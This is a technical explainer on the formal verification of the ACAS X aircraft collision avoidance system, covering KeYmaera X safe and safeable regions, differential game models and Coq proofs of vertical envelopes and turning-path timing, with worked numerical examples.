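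In one example, the ownship and an intruder 16,500 ft ahead are both flying level and closing at 800 ft/s. The pilot receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s) and accelerates at g/4, about 8.04 ft/s².

```
horizontal overlap begins:    (16,500 − 500) / 800            =  20 s
height gained by then:        25 × 20 − 25² / (2 × 8.04)
                              = 500 − 39                      =  461 ft
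underside of the puck:        461 − 100                       =  361 ft
```

The ownship is still climbing during the overlap, which lasts until 21.25 s, so the puck is lowest when the overlap begins. The intruder is safe if it starts less than about 361 ft above the ownship.

The region contains nothing above that height. Even an intruder 10,000 ft higher fails the test. Because the advisory sets no maximum climb rate, the model allows the pilot to climb 10,000 ft in 20 s.

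### The explicit region

The implicit formulation suits a proof, but a computer checking many states needs a formula without "for every t". The explicit formulation provides one by identifying the moment when the puck is lowest during the overlap. Suppose the ownship is descending at 20 ft/s when it receives the same climb advisory, again with a closing speed of 800 ft/s. There are five cases, depending on the distance to the intruder.

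| Distance r in the example | When the puck is lowest | The intruder is safe if |
|---|---|---|
| Less than −500 ft | No overlap, as the aircraft have passed | Always |
| −500 to 1,489 ft | End of the overlap, t = (r + rp)/rv, with the ownship still descending | h < (alo/2)t² + vt − hp |
| 1,489 to 2,489 ft | Bottom of the parabola | h < −v²/(2alo) − hp, here −125 ft |
| 2,489 to 4,976 ft | Start of the overlap, t = (r − rp)/rv, with the ownship gaining speed | h < (alo/2)t² + vt − hp |
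| More than 4,976 ft | Start of the overlap, t = (r − rp)/rv, with the ownship at its target speed | h < vlo·t − (vlo − v)²/(2alo) − hp |

The last row contains the calculation that gave 361 ft. Advisories such as "do not descend faster than 2,000 ft/min" have separate formulas. Their nominal trajectory never stops descending, so the puck is always lowest at the end of the overlap.

Jeannin and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that the implicit and explicit formulations are equivalent whenever the constants satisfy line 1 of the model. These constants never change during a run, so one formula can replace the other in the safety theorem. Quantifier elimination could in principle have produced the explicit formula from the implicit one, but the problem has 18 variables, and the team judged that existing algorithms would take unreasonably long. They worked out the cases by hand from the geometry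 instead.

The researchers first tried to prove safety directly from the explicit formula, which was much harder. It is easier to prove safety with the other formula, prove separately that the two are equivalent, and then use the explicit one for checking. Later research has also made the hand derivation less necessary. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) presents a method that automatically generates an explicit region from a trajectory, and its examples include this ACAS X model.

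### From three dimensions to two

Real encounters are rarely exactly head-on. But as long as the relative horizontal velocity is constant, every encounter is equivalent to a head-on one with a narrower puck. Seen from the ownship, the intruder moves along a straight line. Let n be the distance from the ownship to that line, and x the distance that the intruder still has to travel along it before the closest approach. By Pythagoras' theorem:

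```
r² = x² + n²
r > rp     exactly when     x² > rp² − n²
```

The offset n stays constant while x changes. If n is greater than 500 ft, the aircraft never conflict horizontally. Otherwise, the encounter can be treated as head-on, with x replacing r and a puck half-width of √(rp² − n²).

If the intruder's line passes 300 ft to one side of the ownship, the half-width is √(500² − 300²) = 400 ft. With x = 16,500 ft and all other numbers as in the example, the overlap begins after 20.1 s instead of 20 s, and the limit rises from 361 ft to 364 ft.

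Jeannin and colleagues proved in KeYmaera that the two conditions stay equivalent throughout the motion. The reduction is therefore exact, but it assumes a constant relative velocity, so it doesn't apply if either aircraft turns.

### Pilots who react late

In the second model, the pilot has up to δ seconds to react and may accelerate up or down at any rate up to ad during that time. In the worst case for a climb advisory, the pilot accelerates downwards at ad for the whole delay and only then starts the parabola, from a lower height and with a downward speed.

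This model also covers periods when the system gives the pilot no instructions. ACAS X may display "clear of conflict" if some advisory would still be safe after a longer delay, equal to the time until the system can next issue an advisory plus the pilot's reaction time.

In the example, let the delay be 5 s and ad be g/2, about 16.1 ft/s².

```
height lost in the delay:     (16.1 / 2) × 5²                 =  201 ft
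downward speed afterwards:    16.1 × 5                        =  80.4 ft/s
time left until overlap:      20 − 5                          =  15 s
height change in that time:   25 × 15 − (25 + 80.4)² / (2 × 8.04)
                              = 375 − 691                     = −316 ft
underside of the puck:        −201 − 316 − 100                = −617 ft
```

The intruder is now safe only if it is more than about 617 ft below the ownship. An intruder at the same altitude passed the first test easily but fails this one.

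Most of this change comes from what the pilot may do during the delay, and rather little from the delay itself.

| Pilot's behaviour before complying | Highest safe position of the intruder |
|---|---|
| Reacts at once | 361 ft above |
| Stays level for 5 s | 236 ft above |
| May accelerate downwards at g/6 for 5 s | 41 ft above |
| May accelerate downwards at g/3 for 5 s | 243 ft below |
| May accelerate downwards at g/2 for 5 s | 617 ft below |

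Five seconds of level flight leave the aircraft 125 ft lower than an immediate climb would, and allowing a downward acceleration of g/2 during that time can leave it another 853 ft lower. The pilot in the last row, told to climb, is descending at 4,800 ft/min five seconds later. Jeannin and colleagues accept that such behaviour may be unrealistic, but the proof has to cover it. A state that passes the test is therefore safe even with this pilot, but one that fails may still be safe with any real pilot. The value of ad is thus the first thing to check when using such a region.

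### Why the engineers wanted a different test

In 2015, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues required every advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever (*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*). When the team presented its results, the ACAS X engineers replied that this was too restrictive. Their system deliberately begins with silence or a mild instruction such as "do not climb" and gives a stronger advisory only if the danger grows. Many first advisories therefore fail the test because they would be unsafe if never strengthened, and the engineers regarded these failures as false alarms.

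The engineers had a practical reason for this design. A system that gives strong advice too early and too often distracts pilots, who may start to ignore it, according to Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*. In general, designers rarely build industrial systems with verification in mind, as *Formal verification of ACAS X, an industrial airborne collision avoidance system* notes.

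The team responded by requiring only that an advisory be safeable, meaning that it is already safe or that later advisories can still make it safe. To express this as a formula, they needed to know where the ownship could be when the second advisory arrives. Finding those positions took two intermediate steps.

The first step was to add an upper limit to the motion. After a climb advisory, the pilot may now accelerate at no more than aup, typically g/2, and climb at no more than vup, typically 10,000 ft/min. An aircraft already climbing faster than vup may keep its speed but not increase it. The ownship stays between a lower and an upper nominal trajectory, and the intruder is safe if it is far enough below the lower one or above the upper one to stay clear of the puck. In the example with an immediate reaction, the upper trajectory gives a second limit of about 2,780 ft. An intruder higher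 than that above the ownship now passes the test, as it should, and only heights between 361 ft and 2,780 ft fail.

The second step was to limit the guarantee to the first ε seconds. On its own, the theorem for this model is weak because it doesn't cover what happens after a run ends. After ε seconds, the system must again choose an advisory that passes the test, and if none exists, the run ends. The theorem would still hold even if the real aircraft collided a second later.

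The safeable region removes this gap by requiring a way out at time ε. For a first advisory to climb or not to descend, it has the form:

```
     ( the intruder stays below the lower trajectory until ε,
       and from the lowest state at ε, a stronger climb is safe for ever )
or   ( the intruder stays above the upper trajectory until ε,
       and from the highest state at ε, a descent is safe for ever )
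```

As before, being "below" or "above" the intruder includes leaving room for the puck, and it matters only while the two aircraft overlap horizontally. Checking the extreme states is enough, because a stronger climb that takes the lowest possible ownship over the intruder also takes every higher one over it. The same reasoning applies to a descent from the highest state.

Suppose the first advisory in the example is "do not descend", which permits level flight. This advisory is safe only if the intruder is more than 100 ft below. If the pilot follows it for 5 s and then immediately obeys an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min, the ownship passes over any intruder that started less than 236 ft above it. The calculation is the same as for a pilot who stays level for 5 s before complying. If the intruder is 50 ft below, "do not descend" is therefore unsafe but safeable. With this follow-up,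 the advisory remains safeable for another 5 s until about 8.6 s before the horizontal overlap begins.

The new test distinguishes advisories that delay a needed maneuver while there is still time to make it from those after which no later advisory can ensure safety. Far fewer of the advisories in the ACAS X table fail this test than failed the earlier one.

Jeannin and colleagues did not formally prove that a next advisory always exists in the safeable model. Cleaveland and colleagues later derived this from their own version of the region, whose definition explicitly requires a follow-up target speed to exist. That speed can be any real number, so an analyst applying the definition to ACAS X would have to restrict the choice to advisories the system can give.

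### Safe states that fail the test

The equivalence theorem shows that two formulas describe the same region. Jeannin and colleagues proved that every state in this region is safe, and they gave examples of states outside it that are also safe.

In one example, two aircraft are exactly 500 ft apart horizontally and moving away from each other, with the intruder more than 100 ft above. An advisory to climb fails the test, even though the ownship would need infinite upward acceleration to cause an NMAC before the horizontal distance exceeds 500 ft. An error of this kind, at a single boundary point, has little practical importance.

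A more significant gap is that the safeable region excludes some states that ACAS X could resolve. The region's formula fixes the direction of the second advisory in advance, so either a stronger climb must work for every state the ownship could reach by time ε, or a descent must work for all of them. ACAS X chooses the direction later, based on what the pilot actually did. It can order a climb if the ownship is high and a descent if it is low, which may avoid the intruder in every case even though neither order would work for the whole range.

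Engineers therefore need to investigate only the cases that fail the test, as long as the model's assumptions hold.

### When the intruder also makes choices

All these theorems assume that the intruder keeps its vertical speed, but its pilot may be receiving different instructions. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting advice. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore model the encounter as a two-player game. The ownship must be able to avoid a collision whatever the intruder's pilot might do, including by mistake, though that pilot need not be hostile.

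They use differential game logic, which extends differential dynamic logic with one operator, a raised d. The ownship makes the choices inside this operator, and its opponent makes all the others. With a vertically manoeuvring intruder, the central part of the model is:

```
( keep the advisory, or choose a new one that passes the test L;
  ( ao := *;  ?(−amax ≤ ao ≤ amax) )ᵈ;
  ( ai := *;  ?(−c < ai < c);
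    { r′ = −rv,  h′ = −v,  v′ = ao − ai } )*
)*
```

Here ao is the ownship's vertical acceleration and ai is the intruder's. The inner loop allows the intruder to change its acceleration any number of times before the ownship can respond. This reflects a limitation of ACAS X, which tracks the intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration.

The theorem still has the form P → [α] Q, but it now means that the ownship has a winning strategy, a way of making its own choices that leads to Q whatever the opponent does.

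```
Jeannin and colleagues:       for every advisory that passes the test,
                              for every acceleration that obeys it:
                                  no NMAC with an intruder at constant velocity

Cleaveland and colleagues:    for every advisory that passes the test,
                              there is an ownship acceleration such that
                              for every intruder acceleration within the limit c:
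                                  no NMAC
```

In this game, the opponent chooses the advisory. If the ownship chose it, the theorem would show only that some advisory works, and a real system might give a different one.

After a climb advisory, the ownship's winning strategy is to accelerate upwards at alo + c until its vertical speed relative to the intruder reaches the target, and at c from then on. Even if the intruder climbs as hard as it can, the relative acceleration is at least alo during the first phase, and the relative speed never falls below the target afterwards. Relative to the intruder, the ownship therefore stays on or above the old nominal trajectory. The safe region doesn't change, and the limit in the example is still 361 ft.

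The ownship needs more performance, however. The theorem requires amax to be at least alo + c, so an ownship that can accelerate at g/2 and must achieve a relative acceleration of g/4 can handle an intruder limited to g/4. The model limits acceleration but not climb rate. If the intruder accelerates upward at g/8 for the full 20 s, it reaches about 4,800 ft/min, and the strategy then has the ownship climbing at 6,300 ft/min or more, while the strongest ACAS X advisory requires only 2,500 ft/min.

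The game theorem therefore assumes less about the intruder than the earlier theorem does, but more about the pilot. Jeannin and colleagues' theorem covers every pilot who obeys the advisory. Cleaveland and colleagues prove only that a safe response exists, so a pilot who climbs at the advised speed without matching the intruder's acceleration has no guarantee. ACAS X displays a vertical speed, not an acceleration, so pilots would need additional guidance to follow the winning strategy.

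Another game lets the intruder vary the closing speed between 0 and a maximum vmax, but not turn back and chase the ownship. The safe region must hold for every closing speed in that range. This also covers a changing speed, because the distance travelled depends only on the average speed. In the example, a slower approach does no harm because it gives the ownship more time to climb. If the intruder can raise the closing speed to 1,000 ft/s, the overlap may begin after 16 s and the limit falls to 261 ft.

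Cleaveland and colleagues also prove a safeable version for an intruder that manoeuvres vertically. In that game, the ownship estimates how hard the intruder will accelerate and can revise the estimate if the intruder exceeds it. They have not yet extended the safeable version to changes in closing speed. The ownship never turns in any of their models.

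## Vertical manoeuvres with unpredictable acceleration in Coq

In 2017, several years before the game models, Kouskoulas and colleagues published a Coq development in which both pilots may vary their vertical acceleration unpredictably within stated limits. The theorem covers every combination of the two pilots' choices, so the ownship's pilot doesn't have to match what the intruder does. It also drops the assumption of a constant relative horizontal velocity, which Jeannin and colleagues had acknowledged weakened their guarantee. The team had been checking ACAS X independently since 2013 and needed a method for encounters in which aircraft turn or both receive advice.

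```
for every ownship acceleration that its manoeuvres allow,
for every intruder acceleration that its manoeuvres allow,
for every time t at which horizontal conflict is possible:
    no vertical conflict at t
```

### Horizontal timing first, altitude second

An NMAC occurs only when the aircraft are in horizontal and vertical conflict at the same moment, so the two can be analysed one after the other. The first step is to find the conflict intervals, the periods in which horizontal conflict is possible. Each runs from the earliest time the aircraft might come within 500 ft of each other horizontally to the latest time they might still be that close. Outside these intervals their altitudes don't matter. The second step is to prove that the aircraft are more than 100 ft apart in altitude throughout each interval.

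Suppose an intruder is 16,500 ft ahead and the closing speed may vary between 700 and 900 ft/s.

```
earliest entry:   (16,500 − 500) / 900   =  17.8 s
latest exit:      (16,500 + 500) / 700   =  24.3 s
```

At any one constant speed, the aircraft overlap horizontally for less than 1.5 s. The conflict interval lasts 6.5 s because it has to cover every speed in the range.

The vertical proof takes the conflict intervals as given and uses no other fact about the horizontal motion. For straight flight, the intervals follow from the entry and exit times of a conflict detector. For turning aircraft, *Envelopes and Waves* (Kouskoulas, Machado and colleagues, 2022) shows how to compute them. The conclusion still holds if an interval is too long, but if it leaves out a moment of real horizontal conflict, the vertical theorem does not rule out an NMAC at that moment.

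### What a manoeuvre allows

The Coq model describes each aircraft's vertical motion as a sequence of manoeuvres. A manoeuvre has a duration d, a target range of vertical speeds from vmin to vmax, and four acceleration limits:

```
amin  ≤  aa  <  0  <  ab  ≤  amax
```

The extreme limits amin and amax apply at all times. The other two set the least effort the pilot must make when the aircraft is above (aa) or below (ab) its target range.

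| Vertical speed | Permitted acceleration |
|---|---|
| Above vmax | amin to aa |
| Exactly vmax | amin to 0 |
| Between vmin and vmax | amin to amax |
| Exactly vmin | 0 to amax |
| Below vmin | ab to amax |

The team proved two properties of these rules in Coq. An aircraft outside the target range accelerates towards it at the required rate or more, and an aircraft inside the range stays there until the manoeuvre ends.

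For the advisory "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more", vmin is 25 ft/s, ab is g/4 and vmax is the fastest climb the analyst wants to consider. A pilot's reaction delay is modelled as a manoeuvre with a very wide target range, which leaves the acceleration almost unconstrained. If vmin and vmax both equal the current speed, the only permitted acceleration is zero, so the aircraft flies straight. Sequences of such manoeuvres can represent late compliance, a reversal from descent to climb, or a dive that ends in level flight.

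Sometimes the analyst doesn't know exactly when a pilot will switch from one manoeuvre to the next. In *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues handle this by inserting an extra manoeuvre between the two, which permits everything either of them permits. The switch can then happen at any time during the extra manoeuvre.

### The two limiting trajectories

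A manoeuvre permits infinitely many flights, but two curves are enough to enclose them all. The curves, called limiting trajectories, give the highest and lowest altitudes to consider at each moment. Each is a parabola, while the aircraft accelerates towards one end of the target range, followed by a straight line at that speed. With starting altitude z0, starting speed v0, final speed vt and acceleration a:

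```
z(t) = z0 + v0·t + (a/2)·t²                     while  t < (vt − v0)/a
z(t) = z0 + vt·t − (vt − v0)² / (2a)            afterwards
```

| Limit | Starting speed | Final speed vt | Acceleration a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | Above vmax | vmax | aa, the gentlest slowing allowed |
| Upper | vmax or less | vmax | amax |
| Lower | Above vmin | vmin | amin |
| Lower | vmin or less | vmin | ab, the gentlest climb allowed |

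Kouskoulas and colleagues proved that every flight obeying the rules stays between these two trajectories. Suppose, for example, that an aircraft starts below vmin. Until it reaches vmin, it accelerates upward at ab or more, so its upward speed is never less than that of the lower limiting trajectory. After that, its speed never drops below vmin, which is the limiting trajectory's final speed. Because the aircraft starts at the same altitude as the limiting trajectory and always has at least the same upward speed, it can never be lower.

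The lower limit is the nominal trajectory of the earlier KeYmaera X proofs. In the Coq development, each aircraft has an upper and a lower limit, which together form an envelope of possible altitudes. The envelope can start from a range of altitudes and speeds rather than a single point, which accounts for errors in tracking the intruder. When a manoeuvre ends, the next limiting trajectory starts at the altitude and speed where the previous one ended.

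### Why acceleration has to be continuous

The model requires acceleration to change continuously. Real aircraft behave this way, and the assumption simplifies the proof because the derivative of vertical speed then exists at every moment and equals the acceleration. The team considered allowing jumps in acceleration at the start of each manoeuvre but judged this less realistic and harder to implement in Coq.

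Requiring acceleration to be continuous causes a problem when one manoeuvre follows another. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 10 ft/s under an advisory to climb at 25 ft/s or more, and the system reverses this to a descent at 25 ft/s or more. The aircraft must be accelerating upwards at 8 ft/s² or more just before the change and downwards at 8 ft/s² or more just after it, which is impossible if acceleration is continuous. A theorem about all permitted flights would therefore not apply to this one, however dangerous it was.

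The solution is to insert a short auxiliary manoeuvre between the two. Its limits are loose enough to include both neighbours:

```
target range:             from the lower of the two vmin  to the higher of the two vmax
extreme accelerations:    the lower of the two amin,  the higher of the two amax
required accelerations:   the gentler of the two aa,  the gentler of the two ab
```

In the example, 10 ft/s lies inside the combined target range, so the acceleration may pass smoothly through zero. The auxiliary manoeuvre can be as short as the time the aircraft needs to change its acceleration. It follows the same rules as any other manoeuvre, so the existing theorems cover it.

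### From one quadratic to a whole encounter

The limiting trajectories consist of quadratic and linear pieces, so the difference between any two pieces is also quadratic or linear. Kouskoulas and colleagues use this to build a three-stage test. Each stage is a predicate, a formula that is true or false for given inputs, and none contains the quantifier "for all times".

The first predicate, Γ, decides whether At² + Bt + C is positive throughout an interval from tb to te. If the interval is empty, it is true automatically. Otherwise, one of these conditions must hold:

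```
A > 0:   D < 0,   or   D ≥ 0 and (R1 > te or R2 < tb)
A < 0:   D > 0 and R2 < tb and R1 > te
A = 0:   B > 0 and −C/B < tb,   or   B < 0 and −C/B > te,   or   B = 0 and C > 0

where  D = B² − 4AC,   R1 = (−B − √D)/(2A),   R2 = (−B + √D)/(2A)
```

A parabola that opens upwards is positive everywhere except between its roots, so the interval must end before the first root or begin after the second. A parabola that opens downwards is positive only between its roots, so the interval must lie between them. (In that case R2 is the smaller root, because 2A is negative.)

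Checking only the ends of the interval would not be enough. For example, 5t² − 50t + 120 equals 15 at both 3 s and 7 s, but it is negative between its roots at 4 s and 6 s, reaching −5 at 5 s, so Γ is false for the interval from 3 s to 7 s.

The second predicate, Φ, decides whether one limiting trajectory stays above another by more than the half-height of the puck. Φ compares the ownship's lower limit with the intruder's upper limit to show that the ownship is above the intruder. The two trajectories may change from parabola to line at different times, so Φ applies Γ to each possible combination of pieces.

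| Upper aircraft's lower limit | Lower aircraft's upper limit | When this combination applies |
|---|---|---|
| Parabola | Parabola | Until the first change |
| Parabola | Line | Between the changes, if the lower aircraft's comes first |
| Line | Parabola | Between the changes, if the upper aircraft's comes first |
| Line | Line | After both changes |

Suppose the ownship is flying level, 50 ft above a level intruder, when it receives an advisory to climb at 25 ft/s or more. Its pilot must accelerate at 8 ft/s² or more, and horizontal conflict is possible from 10 s to 20 s.

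```
change from parabola to line:      25 / 8                         =  3.1 s
ownship's lower limit after that:  50 + 25t − 25² / (2 × 8)       =  25t + 11
intruder's upper limit:                                              0
spare separation:                  25t + 11 − 0 − 100             =  25t − 89
```

Only the last row of the table applies, since both limits are straight lines by 10 s. Γ then has A = 0, B = 25 and C = −89. The spare separation reaches zero at 89/25 ≈ 3.6 s, before the conflict interval begins, so the test succeeds. The spare separation is 161 ft at 10 s and 411 ft at 20 s.

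So far the intruder's motion has been fixed in advance. Now it may accelerate upwards at up to 8 ft/s² until it reaches a maximum climb rate.

| Intruder's maximum climb rate | Spare separation | At 10 s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25t − 89 | 161 ft | Safe |
| 10 ft/s | 15t − 83 | 67 ft | Safe |
| 20 ft/s | 5t − 64 | −14 ft | No guarantee |

In the second row, the ownship's pilot only has to follow the advisory and doesn't need to know that the intruder is climbing. The game theorem requires the ownship to match the intruder's acceleration, but it guarantees safety for some intruders that would fail this test.

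The third predicate, Ψ, covers the whole encounter:

```
for every conflict interval:
        the ownship is safely above the intruder during every manoeuvre
   or   the intruder is safely above the ownship during every manoeuvre
```

"Safely above" means that Φ holds for the part of the conflict interval within that manoeuvre. If the two pilots change manoeuvre at different times, the analyst first splits the longer manoeuvres so that the boundaries coincide. This does not affect the analysis, because a 10 s manoeuvre permits exactly the same flights as a 4 s manoeuvre followed by an otherwise identical 6 s one.

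The same aircraft must stay on top for an entire conflict interval, since two aircraft cannot swap altitudes without passing through vertical conflict. They may swap between intervals.

### An encounter with two conflict intervals

Kouskoulas and colleagues illustrate the method with two aircraft on circular paths that cross at two points. They imagine a disc the size of the puck moving along the intruder's circle and note when it touches the ownship's circle. For one choice of ground speeds, horizontal conflict is possible from 11.2 s to 20.7 s and from 43.5 s to 53.0 s.

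The intruder starts above the ownship and dives. The ownship also descends, but less steeply, and after 15 s it follows advice to pull up sharply. The first conflict interval therefore includes 3.8 s of the ownship's descent and 5.7 s of its climb, and Ψ checks each part separately.

The paper shows the altitudes only as a graph, but a similar case is easy to calculate. In this case, the intruder starts 1,200 ft above the ownship and descends at 35 to 45 ft/s. The ownship descends at exactly 20 ft/s for 15 s, then accelerates upwards at 8 to 16 ft/s² until it is climbing at 25 to 40 ft/s. Altitudes are relative to the ownship's starting point.

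| | First interval | Second interval |
|---|---|---|
| Upper aircraft | Intruder | Ownship |
| Moment of least separation | 20.7 s | 43.5 s |
| Lowest altitude of the upper aircraft | 268 ft | 286 ft |
| Highest altitude of the lower aircraft | −185 ft | −323 ft |
| Guaranteed separation | 453 ft | 609 ft |

Both separations are well above 100 ft, so Ψ is true. The aircraft cross altitudes at some time between 26 s and 33 s, but horizontal conflict is impossible then.

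This calculation leaves out the auxiliary manoeuvre at 15 s, which the model needs because the acceleration would otherwise jump from 0 to at least 8 ft/s². If that manoeuvre lasts one second, the ownship's pilot might begin the climb a second later, and the guaranteed separation in the second interval falls by 45 ft.

### Turns, coordinated advice and several aircraft

The vertical theorems don't have to change when the horizontal motion does. An analyst who can compute conflict intervals for a new kind of turn, or for a system that gives horizontal and vertical advice together, can use them in Ψ immediately.

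Ψ can also check coordinated advice, where both aircraft carry ACAS X and receive advisories at the same time. The team's earlier method could not, because it assumed that the intruder kept a constant vertical speed. With more than two aircraft, the analyst applies the test to each pair. Three aircraft need three tests, and the ownship's plan must pass the two that involve it.

A sequence can include a mild first advisory followed by a stronger one, so Ψ can test whether an advisory is safeable as well as whether it is safe. The stronger advisory is another manoeuvre in the sequence and needs no safe region of its own.

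In later work on controllers, Kouskoulas and colleagues extend the yes-or-no test to compute the minimum vertical separation that a plan guarantees. They also proved this method correct in Coq. For the three intruders in the earlier table, the guaranteed separations are 261 ft, 167 ft and 86 ft. If no plan guarantees 100 ft, their controller chooses the plan that guarantees the most separation.

### The cost in caution

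The envelope widens with prediction time. An intruder that may accelerate at 8 ft/s² in either direction, with no limit on its vertical speed, could be 1,600 ft above or below its original path after 20 s. If its vertical speed stays within 25 ft/s of its starting value, it could be 461 ft above or below. A tighter limit allows the test to succeed in more encounters, but the guarantee no longer applies if the real intruder exceeds that limit. Coordinated advice helps because it gives the analyst a reason to expect a particular manoeuvre from the intruder.

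Long conflict intervals have a similar effect, since the envelopes must stay apart for the whole interval. Kouskoulas and colleagues point out that coarse approximations of turning flight remain safe but lead to more conservative manoeuvres, while finer ones take more computing time.

Treating vertical and horizontal motion separately also discards information. An aircraft that climbs steeply may lose ground speed and reach the crossing point later, but the test combines every permitted climb with every moment of possible horizontal conflict. It may therefore reject an encounter because of a combination that no real aircraft could fly.

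Finally, the analyst has to fix the whole sequence of manoeuvres in advance. As with the safeable regions in KeYmaera X, a plan may therefore fail even if a later choice of advisory could still ensure safety. The controller reduces this problem by retesting a library of seven plans every second, using the aircraft's latest positions and speeds.

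## Timing the turns of two aircraft in Coq

The vertical test uses conflict intervals, which are harder to find when aircraft turn. A turning aircraft can reach the same point along many paths of different lengths, so the analyst must know the shortest and the longest. Kouskoulas and colleagues published a Coq library for this problem in 2020 and extended the method from single points to whole areas in 2022.

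### Turn-to-bearing motion

The library models a vehicle that follows a circular arc until its heading has changed by some angle, called the final bearing, and then continues straight along the tangent. The analyst knows only a range for each of three quantities. The ranges below come from the team's main example and work in any consistent units.

| Quantity | Range | What may change during the encounter |
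|---|---|---|
| Turn radius r | 3.22 to 6.89 | Nothing: unknown, but fixed |
| Final bearing θc | 2.41 to 3.62 rad (138° to 207°) | Nothing: unknown, but fixed |
| Speed | 1 to 2 | The vehicle may speed up and slow down throughout |

The assumption of a fixed radius excludes turns in which the pilot holds a constant turn rate while accelerating, because the aircraft then flies a widening curve rather than an arc of a circle. Kouskoulas and colleagues expect the ranges to cover many paths that differ slightly from the model, but they have not yet worked out which ones.

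Suppose the vehicle starts at the origin, heading east, and turns left. After it has travelled a distance d, its position is:

```
while turning (d ≤ r·θc):    x = r sin(d/r)
                             y = r − r cos(d/r)

afterwards:                  x = r sin θc + (d − r·θc) cos θc
                             y = r − r cos θc + (d − r·θc) sin θc
```

These formulas use the distance travelled instead of the time. Two aircraft that fly the same path at different speeds pass through the same points after the same distances, so each geometric theorem needs only one proof, however the speed varies. The analyst uses speed only at the end, dividing a path length by it to get the time.

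In Coq, the predicate `path_segment` states that two functions trace a continuous path, parameterized by distance travelled, from a given start to a given point after a distance D. The functions for turn-to-bearing paths also take as an argument a proof that 0 < r·θc < 2π|r|. This condition means that the radius r and the bearing θc have the same sign (positive for left turns, negative for right turns) and that the turn is less than a full circle. Coq accepts no path that combines a left-hand radius with a right-hand bearing, because no such proof exists.

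### One target, two tangents

Suppose the vehicle turns left with radius 3.22 and its target is the point (0, 8). Two lines through the target touch the turning circle, one at (2.38, 5.39) and the other at (−2.38, 5.39). The vehicle is heading north-west at the first point, straight towards the target, but south-west at the second, directly away from the target, so there it would have to reverse direction on the spot.

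In Coq, choosing the right tangent requires a proof that works for every radius and every target, even though the choice is obvious from a drawing. Kouskoulas and colleagues base the proof on a function κ(θ), the direction from the vehicle to the target when the vehicle's heading is θ.

Defining κ takes some care. The ordinary arctangent of y/x has the same value for north-east and south-west, because the ratio is the same. The two-argument version, atan2(y, x), distinguishes them, but its value jumps from π to −π at due west, its branch cut. If the target is at (−10, 3.22), due west of the centre of the circle, its direction swings slightly to either side of west as the vehicle goes round, and atan2 jumps by a full turn at each crossing. So the library has three versions of κ, with the cut at due west, due east and due south. The directions from a circle to a point outside it span less than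 180°, so they can't include west, east and south together, and at least one version is continuous for any such point.

The tangent points are where κ reaches its maximum and its minimum, so its derivative is zero there. All the versions have the same derivative, and for a left turn its sign is the sign of a quadratic:

```
(2r − y)·u² − 2x·u + y          where u = tan(θ/2)

for r = 3.22 and target (0, 8):
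−1.56·u² + 8 = 0     so  u = ±2.26     and  θ = 2.31 or 3.97 rad
```

It remains to prove that 2.31 is the right heading and 3.97 the wrong one. Let θm be the vehicle's heading on arrival if it turns all the way to the target, which requires a radius of rm:

```
θm = 2·atan2(y, x)              here π, a half turn
rm = (x² + y²) / (2y)           here 4
```

No left-turning path can arrive with a heading above θm, because a smaller radius lowers the heading on arrival and a larger one leaves the target inside the turning circle, where no tangent can reach it. The team proved that κ equals θm/2 only when θ is 0 or θm. Since θm/2 lies between the minimum and the maximum of κ, the intermediate value theorem implies that κ equals θm/2 at some heading between the two tangent headings. The domain leaves out θ = 0, so that heading must be θm. In the example, θm is π, which lies between the tangent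 headings of 2.31 and 3.97, so the heading of 3.97 is above the limit.

### Radius, heading and path length

Given the right tangent, the radius determines the heading on arrival, and the heading determines the radius. Coq has checked both formulas, along with the conditions under which they apply. For a left turn to a target on the left:

```
radius from heading:     R = (x sin θ − y cos θ) / (1 − cos θ)        if θm/2 < θ ≤ θm
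heading from radius:     Θ = 2·atan( (x − √(x² − (2r − y)y)) / (2r − y) )    if r ≤ rm
straight part:           √(x² − (2r − y)y)
path length:             L = r·θ + straight part
```

The formula for Θ needs a correction of 2π for some targets and a separate rule when 2r = y. The short expression for the straight part surprised the team, since the direct calculation involves the sine and cosine of Θ. For the target (0, 8), the formulas give:

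| Radius | Heading on arrival (rad) | Arc | Straight part | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.22 | 2.31 | 7.44 | 3.53 | 10.97 |
| 3.41 | 2.41 | 8.23 | 3.06 | 11.29 |
| 3.70 | 2.61 | 9.65 | 2.19 | 11.84 |
| 4.00 | 3.14 | 12.57 | 0 | 12.57 |

All the columns rise or fall steadily, and two theorems prove that they always do. Of two left-turning paths to the same point, the one with the larger heading on arrival has the larger radius, and the one with the larger radius is longer. This means the shortest and longest paths are at the ends of the permitted range, so the analyst doesn't have to search the values in between.

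The proof about path length took longer than the team had expected because of how Θ behaves near r = rm. In the example, the heading rises by 0.31 rad as the radius goes from 3.9 to 4, with 0.10 rad of that in the last 0.01 and 0.03 rad in the last 0.001. The average slopes over these intervals are about 3, 10 and 32, and they grow without limit as the interval shrinks, because the square root, here 4√(4 − r), falls to zero ever more steeply. The team had hoped to extend the curve into a function with a continuous derivative, but settled for a piecewise continuous one that takes the limiting value at the end of the interval, which was enough for the rest of the proof.

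### The earliest and latest arrival

The limits on final bearing rule out some of these paths. Kouskoulas and colleagues proved which path is shortest and which is longest in each case.

| Situation | Shortest path | Longest path |
|---|---|---|
| The extreme radius gives a permitted bearing | Smallest radius | Largest radius |
| The extreme radius gives a bearing outside the range | Smallest permitted bearing, with the radius it requires | Largest permitted bearing, with the radius it requires |
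| The vehicle can reach the point while still turning | An arc all the way, if no straight approach is permitted | An arc all the way, if its bearing is permitted |

At (0, 8), a radius of 3.22 would mean straightening out at a bearing of 2.31 rad, below the minimum of 2.41. The shortest permitted path therefore uses a bearing of 2.41 and a radius of 3.41. The longest is a half circle of radius 4. The vehicle arrives earliest if it flies the shortest path at full speed, and latest if it flies the longest path at minimum speed:

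```
earliest arrival:    11.29 / 2  =   5.6
latest arrival:      12.57 / 1  =  12.6
```

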